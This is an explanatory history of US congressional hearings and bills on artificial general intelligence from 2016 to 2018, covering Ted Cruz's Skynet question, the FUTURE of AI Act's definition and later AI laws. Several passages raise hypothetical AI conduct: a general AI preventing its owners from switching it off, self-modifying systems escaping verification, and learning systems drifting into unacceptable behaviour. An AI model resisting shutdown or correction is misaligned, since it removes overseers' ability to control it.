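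Brockman was the only witness to give a number. He thought general AI could be "ten to a hundred years away" and preferred to work on questions that people could already answer, which would help with later ones such as job losses. (He gave the House a revised estimate in 2018.) A range that wide is hard to call wrong, but Congress would need to respond very differently to its two ends. It could reasonably leave a problem expected in 2116 to a later Congress. Ten years is less than two Senate terms, and Sherman had argued since 2000 that working out the rules for a new intelligence would take longer than that. The ten years ended in November 2026, two months after OpenAI released Astra, the model that its president thought might already qualify as AGI. Neither The Register nor CRA records a senator asking what Congress should do if general AI were only ten years away.

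According to CRA, the whole panel agreed that there was no imminent threat and that it was time to start thinking about the issue. They were right that no threat was imminent. Agreeing that it was time to think about the issue was a real concession to Cruz, because the witnesses could have told him that the subject was a waste of the Senate's time, as some experts believed.

The witnesses agreed less on what early work meant. Horvitz talked about systems that change their own programming, and about ethics and security in general. Moore pointed out that ethics and responsibility were already a key part of Carnegie Mellon's AI curriculum. Brockman wanted to begin with questions that had answers. Teaching ethics to every student, or studying job losses for years, might not teach anyone how to keep control of a machine smarter than its makers. So the senators heard experts agree that work should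 start now, but could easily have concluded that it had already started.

### The written testimony

Witnesses submit written statements before they know what the members will ask, so the statements are a better guide than their answers to what they planned to say. All three statements touch on the subject of Cruz's question, and two discuss general AI by name.

Moore (2016) went further in writing than at the hearing. He wrote that deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent progress, creates the potential to move beyond narrow AI to general AI, which could undertake "a wide range of complex tasks" and respond in complex environments. This nearly contradicts the remark about idiot savants, though both can be true if the remark describes the AI of 2016 and the written statement describes later systems. He also thought that AI systems might always have limitations and would therefore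 have to work alongside people.

Brockman's written statement looks even harder to reconcile with his spoken answer. He wrote, "We're moving from an era of narrow AI systems to general ones," as if the change had begun, but he told the senators that general AI could be a century away. He was probably using the term in two senses. In writing, he defined general AI systems as ones with suites of different abilities that can solve many tasks and improvise when they run into trouble. That definition does not require a machine to match people at anything, and ChatGPT, which OpenAI released six years later, already met much of it. Spoken estimates of when general AI will arrive usually refer to something closer to human ability, and Brockman's probably did too.

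*Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016) does not discuss general AI under that name. The closest it comes is a paragraph on "integrative intelligence", which means combining abilities such as vision and language in one system. But its section on safety lists several ways AI might cause unintended harm, including attackers interfering with a system and a system taking actions with unforeseen effects. One sentence in the 15-page document adds that some people feared smart systems might modify themselves and shift "their own operating parameters and machinery".

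Horvitz called these fears directions for research, without saying whether they were reasonable, and described the tools. One is verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a system will stay within certain limits, or monitor it to check that it does. Others come from control theory, the study of how to keep machines such as aircraft stable, and from the failsafe designs of older kinds of engineering. He added that some of the guarantees hold only if their assumptions about the world are correct.

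This is a sensible way to treat a fear, since an engineer can work on a list of failures without first settling whether Musk is right. But the tools fit self-modification worst of all the items on the list, because a proof about a program covers only that program, and a system that rewrites itself may become a different one. Moore made a related point in his statement, writing that traditional verification methods are "not fully applicable to systems that learn and continually improve", and he wanted a new science of safety, dependability and trust. Together, the two statements described an unsolved technical problem worth funding, which Cruz could have asked the witnesses about.

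Brockman also gave his best answer to the Skynet question in writing. He reminded the subcommittee that advanced AI had seemed imminent for decades, and argued that governments need objective measurements to tell progress from hype. His example was a contest for self-driving cars that DARPA ran in the Mojave Desert in 2004, in which the best car drove seven miles of a 150-mile course. Three years later, six of eleven teams finished a harder contest in an urban setting. Anyone could see from the results how quickly the cars were improving, without having to trust the people who built them.

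He wanted the government to do the same for AI as a whole by monitoring the field, forecasting its progress and predicting when significant applications would arrive. He expected general systems to need new kinds of tests. This would have helped Congress notice changes in the likely answer to Cruz's question about when Skynet goes online, though it would not have answered the question.

Brockman also argued that safety should come early. The internet's designers had added security as an afterthought, he wrote, and companies such as the retailer Target were still being hacked as a result. He cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper published that summer by researchers at OpenAI, Google, Stanford and Berkeley.

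The three witnesses' main requests to government were as follows.

| Witness | Research | People | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvitz | Public investment in AI research; easier access to government data | Technical education and retraining for workers | Guidelines written jointly by government, industry and civil society, and perhaps formal industry standards later |
| Moore | A national research framework, a shared network of data and knowledge, and prize contests | "Star grants" to keep the top 100 researchers in universities; more fellowships | Research into safety and trust, with places to test new methods |
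| Brockman | At least the existing level of basic research funding; public contests; forecasts of AI progress | Better pay on federal grants; grants that bring in lawyers and philosophers | Regular meetings between a White House subcommittee and industry |

Most of this is about money and training, which is unsurprising from people who ran laboratories. None of the three asked Congress to limit what anyone could build or to set up a body responsible for the risk Cruz had raised. Horvitz's six recommendations do not mention self-modifying systems. Together, the three gave senators several reasons to raise research budgets but no basis for a bill on loss of control. The closest they came was the forecasting work, which Congress could have funded at little cost.

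### The rest of the hearing

The senators spent far more time on other matters. Moore warned of a "talent war" in which a single AI expert added $5 million to $10 million to a company's bottom line, and universities could not keep their professors. John Thune of South Dakota, who chaired the full committee, asked how the United States could win it. Moore thought the effort should begin in middle school, with more mathematics and science.

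Brockman compared about $1 billion a year in research funding from the government with $8 billion from the technology industry, according to Engadget's *US lead on AI will shrink without more funding and education* (2016). Chien said that exploring the solar system needs AI but offers companies no clear financial motive, so the public would have to pay. Horvitz called the law "unsettled" on liability for an intelligent computer's mistakes, where the blame might fall on the programmer, the user or the software.

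The other questions about danger turned the discussion toward the present. Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked which policy concerns were immediate. The Hill's *Lawmakers mull US role in AI technology* (2016) reports that Moore talked about criminals and repressive governments using AI, and Brockman about keeping research open. Gary Peters of Michigan, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, argued that policy moves at "snail speed" and that Congress would be too late if it waited.

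Bill Nelson, a Florida Democrat, also quoted Musk, but on jobs. Musk had predicted that robots could take so many that people would depend on the government for a living. Riley's *Congress Wonders What'll Happen When the Robots Take Our Jobs* treated this as the main question of the day. The hearing came three weeks after a presidential election in which lost jobs had been a big topic, and a senator could discuss that worry with voters much more easily than a question about Skynet. Nelson doubted that truck drivers wanted to retrain for computer work.

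Reporters disagreed about the hearing's main subject, but none of them thought it was superhuman AI. Riley thought jobs dominated, Engadget emphasised competition with China and India, and CRA stressed the importance of federal research funding. CRA had a stake in that funding, since its members depend on it and Moore sat on its government affairs committee. The Hill mentioned public fears about AI but not Skynet.

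Some of the coverage of Cruz's interest mocked him. In its preview the day before the hearing, Gizmodo pretended to doubt that he was human and denied rumours that he wanted to build a farm full of robots to kill. It also contrasted Horvitz's optimism with the views of the signatories of the 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons. Engadget described the main exchange only as "Cruz's limp Skynet joke" before turning to computer security, which it considered the pressing concern, but it praised senators of both parties for taking the experts seriously.

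Cruz asked about Skynet. The reference let him quickly explain loss of control to people who had never thought about it, and pass the question off as a joke if they laughed. But it also invited the witnesses to talk about Hollywood, and made it easier for reporters to treat his question as a joke. Route Fifty just printed the question and the answer.

### Cruz's later view of AI risk

Cruz correctly predicted that the hearing would not be the last on AI, but there is little sign that he or his subcommittee followed up on the Skynet question. A different subcommittee ran the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing on machine learning in December 2017, according to the title page of the committee's *Digital Decision-Making* (2019).

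When Congress took up AI in earnest in 2023, Cruz was the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. In the committee's *Sen. Cruz: AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives*, he cautioned against letting fear of a new technology lead to a "new regulatory superstructure" that would make the country less competitive against China. He preferred narrow laws against particular harms. His favourite example, in the committee's *Sen. Cruz: Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a bipartisan measure against revenge pornography and sexual deepfakes.

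Cruz became chairman in 2025 and in May held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", at which OpenAI's Sam Altman testified. In 2016, Brockman had asked the Senate for public measurement of AI and early coordination on safety. When Altman was asked about having the National Institute of Standards and Technology set standards for AI, he answered, "I don't think we need it", but said it could help, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. Afterwards Cruz said losing the race to China would be "catastrophic", as Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz* reported.

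That September he released a plan for AI legislation. Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) called the approach "light-touch" and noted that it could override state rules. An accompanying draft bill, the SANDBOX Act, would make it easier for companies to use AI in new ways that older federal regulations obstruct. Steidler's *AI Values Take Center Stage in Senate Hearing, Sen. Cruz Announcement* quotes him as calling the race with China "existential to the future of the American economy and, frankly, our values". Musk had used the word "existential" for the danger from AI itself in the talk that Cruz quoted in 2016.

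Cruz has not denied that AI is risky. At two conferences the same week, he argued for both speeding up AI and managing its risks, and the committee published his remarks as *We Must Do Both*. But he also said there that AI was coming "whether you like it or not", so the question was which nation would win. Most of his opening statement in 2016 was also about China, but he has since stopped treating the danger from the machines as a separate question.

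Cruz eventually put the Skynet question to Musk in person, asking how likely robots were to wipe out the human race, according to Creepy Catalog's *Ted Cruz Went on 'The View'*. Musk put the chance at 20 per cent, or perhaps 10, within five to ten years, and added that the glass was 80 to 90 per cent full. Musk also said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. Cruz replied "Holy crap", and he told the story again on the television programme *The View* in 2026.

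The estimate was one man's guess, with no reported reasoning behind it. But it gave the chance of disaster as well as the date, the kind of answer Cruz had failed to get from four experts in 2016. A senator who believed even the lower figure would have to rank AI above nearly every other danger to his constituents.

In September 2026, Cruz told Politico, "I'd rather they be American killer robots and not Chinese killer robots". Nellis (2026), in *I'd Rather We Not Build Killer Robots At All*, called this possibly the craziest thing he had ever heard from the senator. *Si van a ser robots asesinos, que sean estadounidenses* (2026), by the Russian state broadcaster RT, reports Cruz's reasoning that nobody can stop AI development while China is going at full speed.

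There is a serious argument behind the line. If China will build these systems regardless of what the United States does, and if American developers would take more care, then an American lead makes everyone somewhat safer. But the argument depends on that extra care, which is harder to expect during a race. The argument is also strongest for robots that obey their owners, since a country would rather own such weapons than face them. If nobody can control the robots, as with the American-built Skynet in the films, it matters much less who built them.

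## A definition of artificial general intelligence in a bill of December 2017

On December 12, 2017, members of both parties introduced the FUTURE of AI Act, which defined artificial general intelligence and would have set up a committee to advise the Secretary of Commerce on AI. A 2003 statute had included Brad Sherman's clause on AI "which exceeds human capacity", without defining the phrase. The bill's Senate sponsors were Democrats Maria Cantwell of Washington and Ed Markey of Massachusetts, and Republican Todd Young of Indiana. John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, and Pete Olson, a Texas Republican, led it in the House. The bill died in committee. A law enacted three years later used the term "artificial general intelligence" but did not define it.

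### The wording

The House and Senate versions of the bill define AGI in the same words, as Gin (2018) noted. The House version, the *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2017), defines AGI as a "notional future artificial intelligence system" whose behaviour appears at least as intelligent as a person's across a wide range of activities. Its next paragraph defines narrow AI as a system for specific applications, such as strategic games, language translation, self-driving vehicles and image recognition.

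Most of this wording had already appeared in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a White House report from October 2016, which gave the same four examples of narrow AI. The main difference is at the end of the AGI definition, where the bill replaced "the full range of cognitive tasks" with "the range of cognitive, emotional, and social behaviors". This change made the definition considerably stricter, but the sponsors do not seem to have explained it.

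The phrase "notional future" implied that no such system existed and that perhaps none ever would. Taken literally, it means that a system somebody had built could not be AGI, because it would be neither notional nor in the future. A court would probably overlook this, but the wording suggests that the drafters were describing an idea and had no plans to regulate a product.

The words "apparently intelligent behavior" base the definition on how a machine behaves, so it would not have to be conscious or understand what it was doing. Sherman compared ChatGPT to a parrot in 2023, but a machine that only imitated people would meet this definition if it did so well enough.

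The behaviour must be "at least as advanced as a person", so superintelligence would count too. The bill does not specify which person. Matching an average adult is much easier than matching the best specialist in every field, and a forecaster might expect it to happen years earlier.

The final phrase is the hardest part of the definition to meet, because it includes emotional and social behavior. A machine that could do the work of any lawyer, engineer or chemist but was bad at comforting a friend would fall short. OpenAI's definition, published in April 2018, is about economically valuable work and has no emotional or social part. The bill's definition is a reasonable description of a complete artificial person but a poor guide to when Congress should start worrying, because a machine could replace an accountant or disable its own off switch without emotional or social skill.

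Some systems also fit neither definition. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released five years later, was hardly narrow AI in the bill's sense, because it was not limited to one application area. But it fell well short of matching a person across the whole range of behaviour.

### What the definition did in the bill

The bill mentioned AGI in only one duty, which was for the advisory committee to advise the Secretary on matters relating to the development of both general and narrow AI. The bill listed ten topics for that advice, including competitiveness, retraining for workers, legal responsibility for an AI system's violations of the law, and opportunities in rural communities, but none was about keeping control of an AI system.

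The committee also had to carry out a study and report to Congress within 540 days. The study's twelve named subjects refer only to "artificial intelligence". A final item allowed the committee to study any other matter it thought appropriate, which could have included general AI, but the committee could also have completed the study and report without discussing AGI. It would then have neglected part of its duty to advise, though probably nobody would have objected.

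The definition was also nearly redundant, because the bill's general definition of AI already covered AGI. John Frank Weaver (2018), in *Everything Is Not Terminator*, joked that a good lawyer could fit a Magic 8 Ball, the fortune-telling toy, into part of that general definition. The committee's duties would have been almost the same if the bill had dropped both narrower definitions and used "artificial intelligence" in the advice clause.

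Lawyers who read the bill disagreed about whether the distinction was worth making. Weaver, an attorney who wanted a federal agency to regulate AI, called it "nice but unnecessary", taking the word "notional" as an admission that AGI was "not happening any time soon". The law firm Blank Rome, in *Congress Takes Aim at the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence*, presumed that later laws would treat the two kinds of AI differently, in which case those laws could build on the bill's definitions.

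General AI was an obvious subject for the bill's advisory committee, whose purpose was to look ahead, although Weaver is right that a regulator has little use for rules about a product that does not exist. He also praised a clause that let the committee revise the bill's definitions, reasoning that AI was developing quickly and the law might not keep up. That is a good reason for the clause, but it is hard to reconcile with his confidence that AGI could wait. The same clause would have let the committee, with six of its 19 voting members from private industry, change what counted as AGI without going back to Congress.

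The sponsors' priorities were economic and social. The Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young Introduces Bill to Promote and Understand the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) presents the committee as a way to examine AI's "economic opportunities and impacts". The bill's opening "sense of Congress" section gives the committee four priorities: investment and competitiveness, changes in the workforce, unbiased AI, and privacy. General AI is not among them. The bill may include it only because the drafters borrowed a pair of definitions from the White House and kept both.

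The bill attracted little further support. Delaney introduced it with six cosponsors, and ProPublica's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* lists eight and dates the last major action to May 22, 2018. The Senate version never got past referral to the Commerce Committee, and LegiScan, which tracks legislation, marks it "dead".

### The hearing on the same day

The Senate subcommittee on communications and technology held a hearing on machine learning on the morning of December 12. All three Senate sponsors attended, but none raised general AI. Cantwell asked about cybersecurity, Markey about net neutrality and children's toys, and Young about jobs. Young also invited suggestions for what the proposed committee should study.

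Other senators did raise the subject. The transcript published by the Senate Commerce Committee contains three exchanges about it and a written question that came closer to the topic of loss of control than any of the exchanges did.

Two witnesses had dismissed general AI in their prepared statements. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued that fears of AI wiping out humanity rest on the notion that AGI is "feasible, imminent, and uncontrollable", though the fear does not depend on AGI being imminent. He expected such systems to exist only in Hollywood scripts for the foreseeable future.

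Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, wrote that there was "no clear technical path" to general AI and that policy should therefore focus on narrow AI for at least the next decade. Less than nine years later, OpenAI released Astra, which may be AGI.

Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, asked whether Felten's remark meant that general AI was "more science fiction", like a James Bond film. Felten agreed that it was "today". He could not rule out general AI far in the future and thought people should be alert to it, but he wanted the agenda to be based on narrow AI.

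Young then asked which assumptions about AI and jobs were too alarmist, or not alarmist enough. Dario Gil, who ran AI research at IBM, answered that people often framed the discussion around general AI, which was "decades away at best". Young did not ask further about general AI and turned to Castro, who criticised a well-known forecast of job losses.

Late in the hearing, Cruz repeated the question he had asked in 2016. He quoted Stephen Hawking on machines that redesign themselves and Elon Musk on "summoning the demon", and said Bill Gates was also worried. According to the transcript, he asked how concerned people should be about "the prospect of general AI". This makes it more likely that "the general prospects of AI" in the 2016 transcript was a transcription error. He then asked when Skynet would go online, another reference to *Terminator*.

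Felten replied, "Hopefully never," which was a hope rather than an estimate, and Cruz told him that was the right answer. Felten then argued that experts disagreed about how likely such scenarios were, but virtually all of them thought general AI was far off. He added that the people most involved in AI research tended to be the most sceptical. He also said that today's risks were "baby versions" of the ones general AI would bring, so the policies that already made sense were also the right preparation.

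The last part matters most, because if it is true, the date of AGI hardly affects what Congress should do now. It was also close to the position of the 2016 White House report, which Felten had worked on as the government's deputy chief technology officer. The argument works well for some problems, since better testing and clearer accountability are useful for a hiring program and would be useful for a general AI too. It works less well for loss of control. The owners of a biased hiring program can switch it off and fix it, but a general AI might prevent them from doing that, so policies that depend on correcting mistakes afterwards are poor preparation for it.

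Gil agreed with Felten. He told Cruz that most practitioners would put general AI 20 or more years away, and that when scientists give a figure like that, it is "our code word for saying we just don't know". He still thought it would be a mistake to base present policy on a hypothetical that nobody had a credible path to reaching. Earlier that morning he had given Young a more definite answer, "decades away at best". A senator who took his answer to Cruz seriously would have had some reason to ask for precautions. Cruz thanked the witnesses, and the next senator asked about training workers.

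The witnesses in 2016 told Cruz that it was time to start thinking about the problem, but a year later he heard that existing policies were enough.

Roger Wicker, the subcommittee's chairman, asked the narrower question of whether a hostile power could let an AI system decide for itself to launch a cyberattack. Gil said that was possible, and Felten compared it to a computer virus, which already spreads without further instructions. Victoria Espinel, who represented software companies, thought the person who set up the system would still have made the decision. Wicker was worried about an enemy deliberately giving up control, which is a different danger from a system that its owners cannot stop.

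After the hearing, Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, asked Gil in writing how IBM's principles would prevent a system that keeps learning after its release "from developing unacceptable behavior over time". His question was about losing control of an AI system, and it did not mention films or celebrities.

This question got the most detailed answer. Gil wrote that existing products learn only within one narrow task, but that researchers were working on systems that could acquire new skills on their own. He described several safeguards. Engineers could restrict the actions a robot could take, or design it to call for human help in an unfamiliar situation. They could also train a system before release to obey certain limits, let only humans change those limits, and give the limits priority over anything the system learned later.

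These are sensible aims, but Gil did not explain how to make sure a capable system would keep to them. He also quoted IBM's position that its systems "will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency", which assumes that the hardest part of the problem will not arise. Peters could not follow up, and the committee did not print the exchange until 2019.

### AGI in the laws of 2018 and 2020

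Congress next defined AI in the defence authorisation act that President Trump signed in August 2018. Section 238 required the Defense Department to coordinate its work on AI. The five parts of its definition are so similar to those in the FUTURE of AI Act that one set of drafters probably copied from the other, or both copied from a common draft. The section leaves out the Turing test and the separate definitions of narrow and general AI, but AGI would still count as AI under it because the definition includes systems designed to think or act like a human.

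The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 introduced a new definition of AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". This describes ordinary software better than the five-part list does. It suits the systems that worried Cruz and Sherman poorly, because a machine that had begun to choose its own objectives might fall outside it.

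| Measure | Definition of AI | Definition of AGI | Duty that mentions AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUTURE of AI Act, 2017 (not enacted) | Five-part list | Yes | Advice to the Secretary of Commerce |
| Defence authorisation act, 2018, section 238 | Similar five-part list | No | None |
| National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | System with human-defined objectives | No | Advice on progress toward AGI |

There seems to be no recorded reason why either law dropped the definition. The simplest explanation for its omission from section 238 is that the section dealt with programmes the Pentagon already had, for which a "notional future" category was no use.

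The 2020 act did keep the term. It became law on January 1, 2021, as part of a defence bill that Congress passed over Trump's veto. Like the FUTURE of AI Act, it required the Secretary of Commerce to set up an advisory committee on AI. Among other things, the committee must advise the president on the state of the science, including "progress toward artificial general intelligence".

This instruction was clearer than the one in the 2017 bill because it was specifically about progress. But the act does not define AGI, so the advisers had to choose their own definition. The 2017 definition would have required them to consider machines' emotional and social behaviour. They could have ignored both under a definition based on paid work, and might then have reported that AGI was much closer. The Commerce Department named the first advisers in April 2022, seven months before the release of ChatGPT.

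## The House Science Committee hearing of June 2018

On June 26, 2018, two subcommittees of the House Science Committee held a joint hearing with general AI as its stated subject. Members had to raise the subject themselves at the Senate hearings of 2016 and 2017, but the majority staff announced it in advance for this one. According to the committee's *Hearing Charter* (2018), members would learn the difference between narrow and general intelligence and examine current research to advance AGI. Members discussed AGI by name, and two expert witnesses disagreed about it. But the hearing lasted less than two hours, and members spent most of it on jobs, education and competition with other countries.

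### Comstock's opening statement

Barbara Comstock, a Virginia Republican who chaired the research subcommittee, spoke first. She explained narrow AI with the example of a machine that excels at poker but cannot parallel park a car. She said AGI "refers to intelligent behavior across a range of cognitive tasks". This definition is much looser than the one in the FUTURE of AI Act, because it doesn't require the machine to match a person at any of the tasks. ChatGPT would arguably have met it in 2022. Comstock added that many people take the term to mean robots with human intelligence, as in *Blade Runner* or *The Terminator*.

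Before the witnesses spoke, Comstock, who was chairing the hearing, said that "we are decades away from realizing such AGI systems". She then quoted Elon Musk's remark that AI is a "fundamental risk" to civilization, and asked whether AGI might one day evolve to a point where "we will lose control over machines of our own creation". She called the idea farfetched but noted that scientists were discussing it. Ted Cruz had earlier raised the same worry with witnesses as a joke about Skynet, but Comstock stated it directly.

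But she then turned to the short term, saying that her constituents cared about "less existential issues" such as cybersecurity, privacy and jobs. She described two of her own bills, which dealt with jobs and with federal support for AI development. In the text her office released, which is also in the printed record, she promised to explore "the bright and the dark side" of a future with AGI. When she spoke, she said "challenging" instead of "dark".

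Daniel Lipinski of Illinois, the senior Democrat on her subcommittee, thought AI was the stuff of dreams and strongly feared that it could also be the stuff of nightmares. He thought questions about "a world of humans and intelligent robots" were a little further off, but he expected Congress to have to deal with them and wanted it to be ready. The three other members who made opening statements talked about China's spending, quantum computing, the energy industry and supercomputers, and did not mention general AI.

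### What GAO had found

Tim Persons was chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits programmes and assesses technologies for Congress. He defined general AI as a system as intelligent as people, or possibly more so, and told members that it was "unlikely to be fully achieved for decades if at all". His position at GAO made this forecast sound like an official finding.

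Persons came to present a technology assessment that GAO had published in March, *Artificial Intelligence: Emerging Opportunities, Challenges, and Implications*. To prepare it, GAO brought 21 experts from universities, companies, government and nonprofits to Washington for two days in July 2017, and each gave at least one presentation. GAO's staff also interviewed other specialists, read the literature and had two outside experts review the draft.

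The four subjects chosen for close study were cybersecurity, automated vehicles, criminal justice and financial services. The experts' recommendations suited those subjects. They wanted companies and agencies to share more data, regulators to set up "sandboxes" where firms could test products safely, and researchers to build systems that could explain their decisions. They also wanted more research on jobs and on how to build ethical rules into software.

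GAO wrote little about general AI in the assessment. It defined the term and gave two fictional examples, Hal from *2001* and Data from *Star Trek*, the same pair Brad Sherman had used in his 2007 speech. On timing, GAO wrote only that "some observers believe" general AI is unlikely to arrive for decades, and it did not name the observers. In its summary, GAO cautioned that the opinions in the assessment were not necessarily those of every participant or of GAO itself.

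Persons kept the cautious wording in his written testimony, but when he spoke, he left out "some observers believe" and added "if at all". The members therefore heard a firmer and more sceptical judgement than GAO had published. After the hearing, Comstock sent him written questions about AGI, and he replied that the assessment "did not explicitly focus on narrow AI versus AGI".

Decades may still have been a reasonable estimate in 2018. Edward Felten had told the Senate six months earlier that virtually all experts thought general AI was far off. But GAO had not investigated the question, and a meeting about cars, criminal justice, finance and cybersecurity was a poor way to answer it. Near the end of the hearing, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, also pointed out that the experts had met a year before, and he thought even a year was enough to make opinions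 about AI somewhat dated.

### Brockman's case for an earlier date

Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who had testified to Cruz's subcommittee in 2016, said AGI "might actually be in reach sooner than commonly expected". He defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In writing, he gave starting companies, making business deals and writing books as examples of such work. This definition was much stricter than the one in his 2016 statement.

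Brockman told members that AI is built on data, algorithms and computing power. He thought data was becoming less of an obstacle, because programs could now learn from unlabelled material. OpenAI had recently trained one program on 7,000 books. No member asked about this program, which was the first of the GPT language models that led to ChatGPT.

His main evidence was computing power. OpenAI had found that the amount of computation in the largest AI training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, for a total increase of 300,000 times. The two numbers fit together. It takes a little over 18 doublings to multiply something by 300,000, and 18.2 doublings of three and a half months each take about 64 months, or five years and four months. (Brockman called it six years, but six full years at that rate would have meant growth of more than 1.5 million times.)

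He compared this with Moore's law, the long-running tendency of computer chips to improve exponentially, which he took to mean doubling every 18 months. That gives about three and a half doublings in 64 months, or roughly 12-fold growth.

To illustrate the difference, Brockman asked members to imagine a phone battery that lasted a day, then improved until it lasted 800 years, and five years later lasted 100 million. These figures are about right. A battery that lasted 300,000 days would run for 821 years. Another five years would add about 17 doublings, multiplying that by 145,000 to nearly 120 million years. OpenAI expected the trend to continue for at least those five years without any breakthrough in hardware.

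The comparison with Moore's law was inexact because Moore's law is about chips, whereas OpenAI had measured whole training runs, which also grow when a laboratory buys more chips or runs them for longer. Brockman acknowledged in writing that part of the growth came from learning to use many computers at once. Chips that merely kept to Moore's law for the next five years would have provided about a tenfold increase. The remaining factor of more than 14,000 would have had to come from specialised chips and much larger budgets. Brockman was counting on the specialised chips, and said that OpenAI was tracking more than 45 companies developing new hardware for AI.

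Neural networks, the technique behind nearly all the recent progress, had become far better at recognising images and speech as computers grew faster. But nobody knew how much computation general AI would need, or whether any amount would be enough without new ideas, and Brockman did not claim to know. In 2016 he had told senators that general AI was at least ten years away. He now said that, given the rapid progress, "we can't confidently rule it out" within the next five.

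He said that the core danger of AGI was rapid change, and described three forms it might take:

- machines that pursue goals their operators have specified badly
- malicious people who take over systems already in use
- an economy that grows out of control for its own sake, without improving people's lives

Of these risks, only the badly specified goal could lead to loss of control in the usual sense. A hijacked system would still be under someone's control, though the wrong person's. It is less clear what he meant by a runaway economy, and no member asked him to explain. In writing, he also warned that a military arms race toward AGI would pressure countries to use it before verifying that it was safe.

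A fourth witness, Jaime Carbonell of Carnegie Mellon University, missed the hearing because of a medical emergency. He had worked on AI for over 40 years, and his written testimony includes a section on AGI that takes a position between Persons's and Brockman's. He wrote that a person who can drive a car will soon manage a van, but that moving a self-driving car's software to a small truck might end in disaster because the software would misjudge distances, braking and turns. He called teaching machines to carry over what they have learned "a small but important step towards AGI". He expected progress to come from many such steps, and left open whether they would lead to AGI. Two members quoted other parts of his testimony at the hearing, but nobody mentioned the section on AGI.

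| Speaker | What general AI means | When it might arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Comstock | Intelligent behaviour across a range of cognitive tasks | Decades away |
| Persons | Intelligence on a par with people's, or possibly beyond it | Not for decades, if at all |
| Brockman | Highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work | Unknown, but possibly within years |
| Carbonell | Adaptive intelligence that performs reasonably well across many tasks | Gradually, if it is achievable |

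### Lipinski, Veasey and Esty

Lipinski immediately asked why Brockman's view of AGI differed from GAO's, and whether GAO was missing something. According to the transcript, this was the only time anyone asked the witnesses to respond to each other about AGI.

Brockman said he did not know the GAO report well enough to comment on it, although OpenAI had taken part in the study. He complained that people usually argued about AGI from emotion or intuition, and repeated the figures on the growth in computing power. As long as that growth continued, he said, "we're in a fog". He meant that nobody could rule out AGI happening soon, not that it would, and he compared its importance to the agricultural revolution.

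Persons answered that many people in the field were "mildly skeptical" about how fast general AI would come, which was much milder than "if at all". He did not dispute Brockman's figures, but argued that the problem is extremely complex and that human intelligence is hard to mimic when nobody has properly defined or understood it.

Brockman's written testimony contains a possible reply. Programmers once had to work out the rules for a task themselves, but a neural network could learn to categorise images from examples, and did so better than any program with handwritten rules. So engineers may not need to understand a skill to build a machine that has it. This had proved true of recognising a cat in a photograph, but the two men disagreed about whether it would also be true of running a company. Lipinski might have got them to say so, but he had only five minutes. He interrupted Persons,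 apologised for the lack of time, and asked about jobs.

The two positions were also less opposed than they sounded, because something can be unlikely for decades and still be impossible to rule out sooner. A person who thought there was a one-in-ten chance of AGI within ten years could have agreed with both witnesses. Nobody asked either man for a probability, which would have helped Congress decide whether to prepare. Congress might well want to prepare for a one-in-ten chance of something on the scale of the agricultural revolution, but could safely ignore a one-in-a-million chance.

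Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, asked how much people should worry about the "doomsday-like" predictions, and what Congress could do to make AI development more responsible. Brockman replied that thinking about AGI in 2018 was like thinking about the internet in the late 1950s, except that the changes would come much faster. He said he thought there were "real risks" from malicious users, technology that was not built safely, and systems whose owners or values most people would not accept.

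Persons said he agreed, but advised members to be clear-eyed about risks and not to let science fiction drive them. He thought risks depended on context, so those of automated vehicles would differ from those of financial services. That is sound advice for regulating cars or banks, but it didn't help Veasey with general AI, which could work in every context. Veasey then asked about a report on malicious uses of AI that OpenAI had helped to write, and the discussion moved from machines that nobody controls to criminal misuse. Brockman gave the example of a hacker who seizes control of a fleet of self-driving cars.

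Elizabeth Esty, a Democrat from Connecticut, came closest to making general AI her main subject. She said her state had plenty of innovation in narrow AI, but "for us really the issue is more about that general AI". She thought Brockman's figures made Moore's law look puny. She then turned to other subjects, asking whether the country needed centres where ethicists could work with technologists, and how to get a wider range of people into the field. She worried that AI built from a narrow set of life experiences would give narrow results.

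Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, also used Veasey's word "doomsday". She had co-founded AI4ALL, a nonprofit that introduces underrepresented high-school students to AI research. If people woke up in 20 years and still saw a lack of diversity among the field's leaders and practitioners, she said, "that would be my doomsday scenario". She gave three reasons: everyone should share in the new jobs, a broad range of talent produces better ideas, and biased systems treat people unjustly. Face-recognition programs, for instance, could be more accurate for white men than for others.

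These were real problems that, unlike AGI, already existed. But Li had answered a different question from the one Veasey had asked. A diverse team can also give a machine the wrong goal, and its diversity would not make the machine easier to switch off. Her answer would address his question only if the disaster he had in mind was too remote to deserve attention, and she did not argue that at the hearing.

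Brockman agreed with Esty about diversity. On ethics, he said that the benefits of the technology belonged to everyone, and that decisions about it should not be "in the hands solely of people like me".

### Jobs, schools and competition

Twelve members questioned the witnesses. Only Lipinski, Esty and Randy Weber of Texas, the Republican chairman of the energy subcommittee, used the term AGI or general AI. Veasey asked about doomsday without using either term. Comstock had raised a question about losing control, but she used her five minutes to ask Li how AI might change education and then the other witnesses how universities and companies could work with government.

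Weber read Brockman's definition of AGI back to him and asked what "most economically valuable work" meant. The phrase could mean most of the work that has economic value, or only the work that is worth the most. Brockman said that the field had not agreed on a definition, and mentioned starting companies and cleaning up disaster sites.

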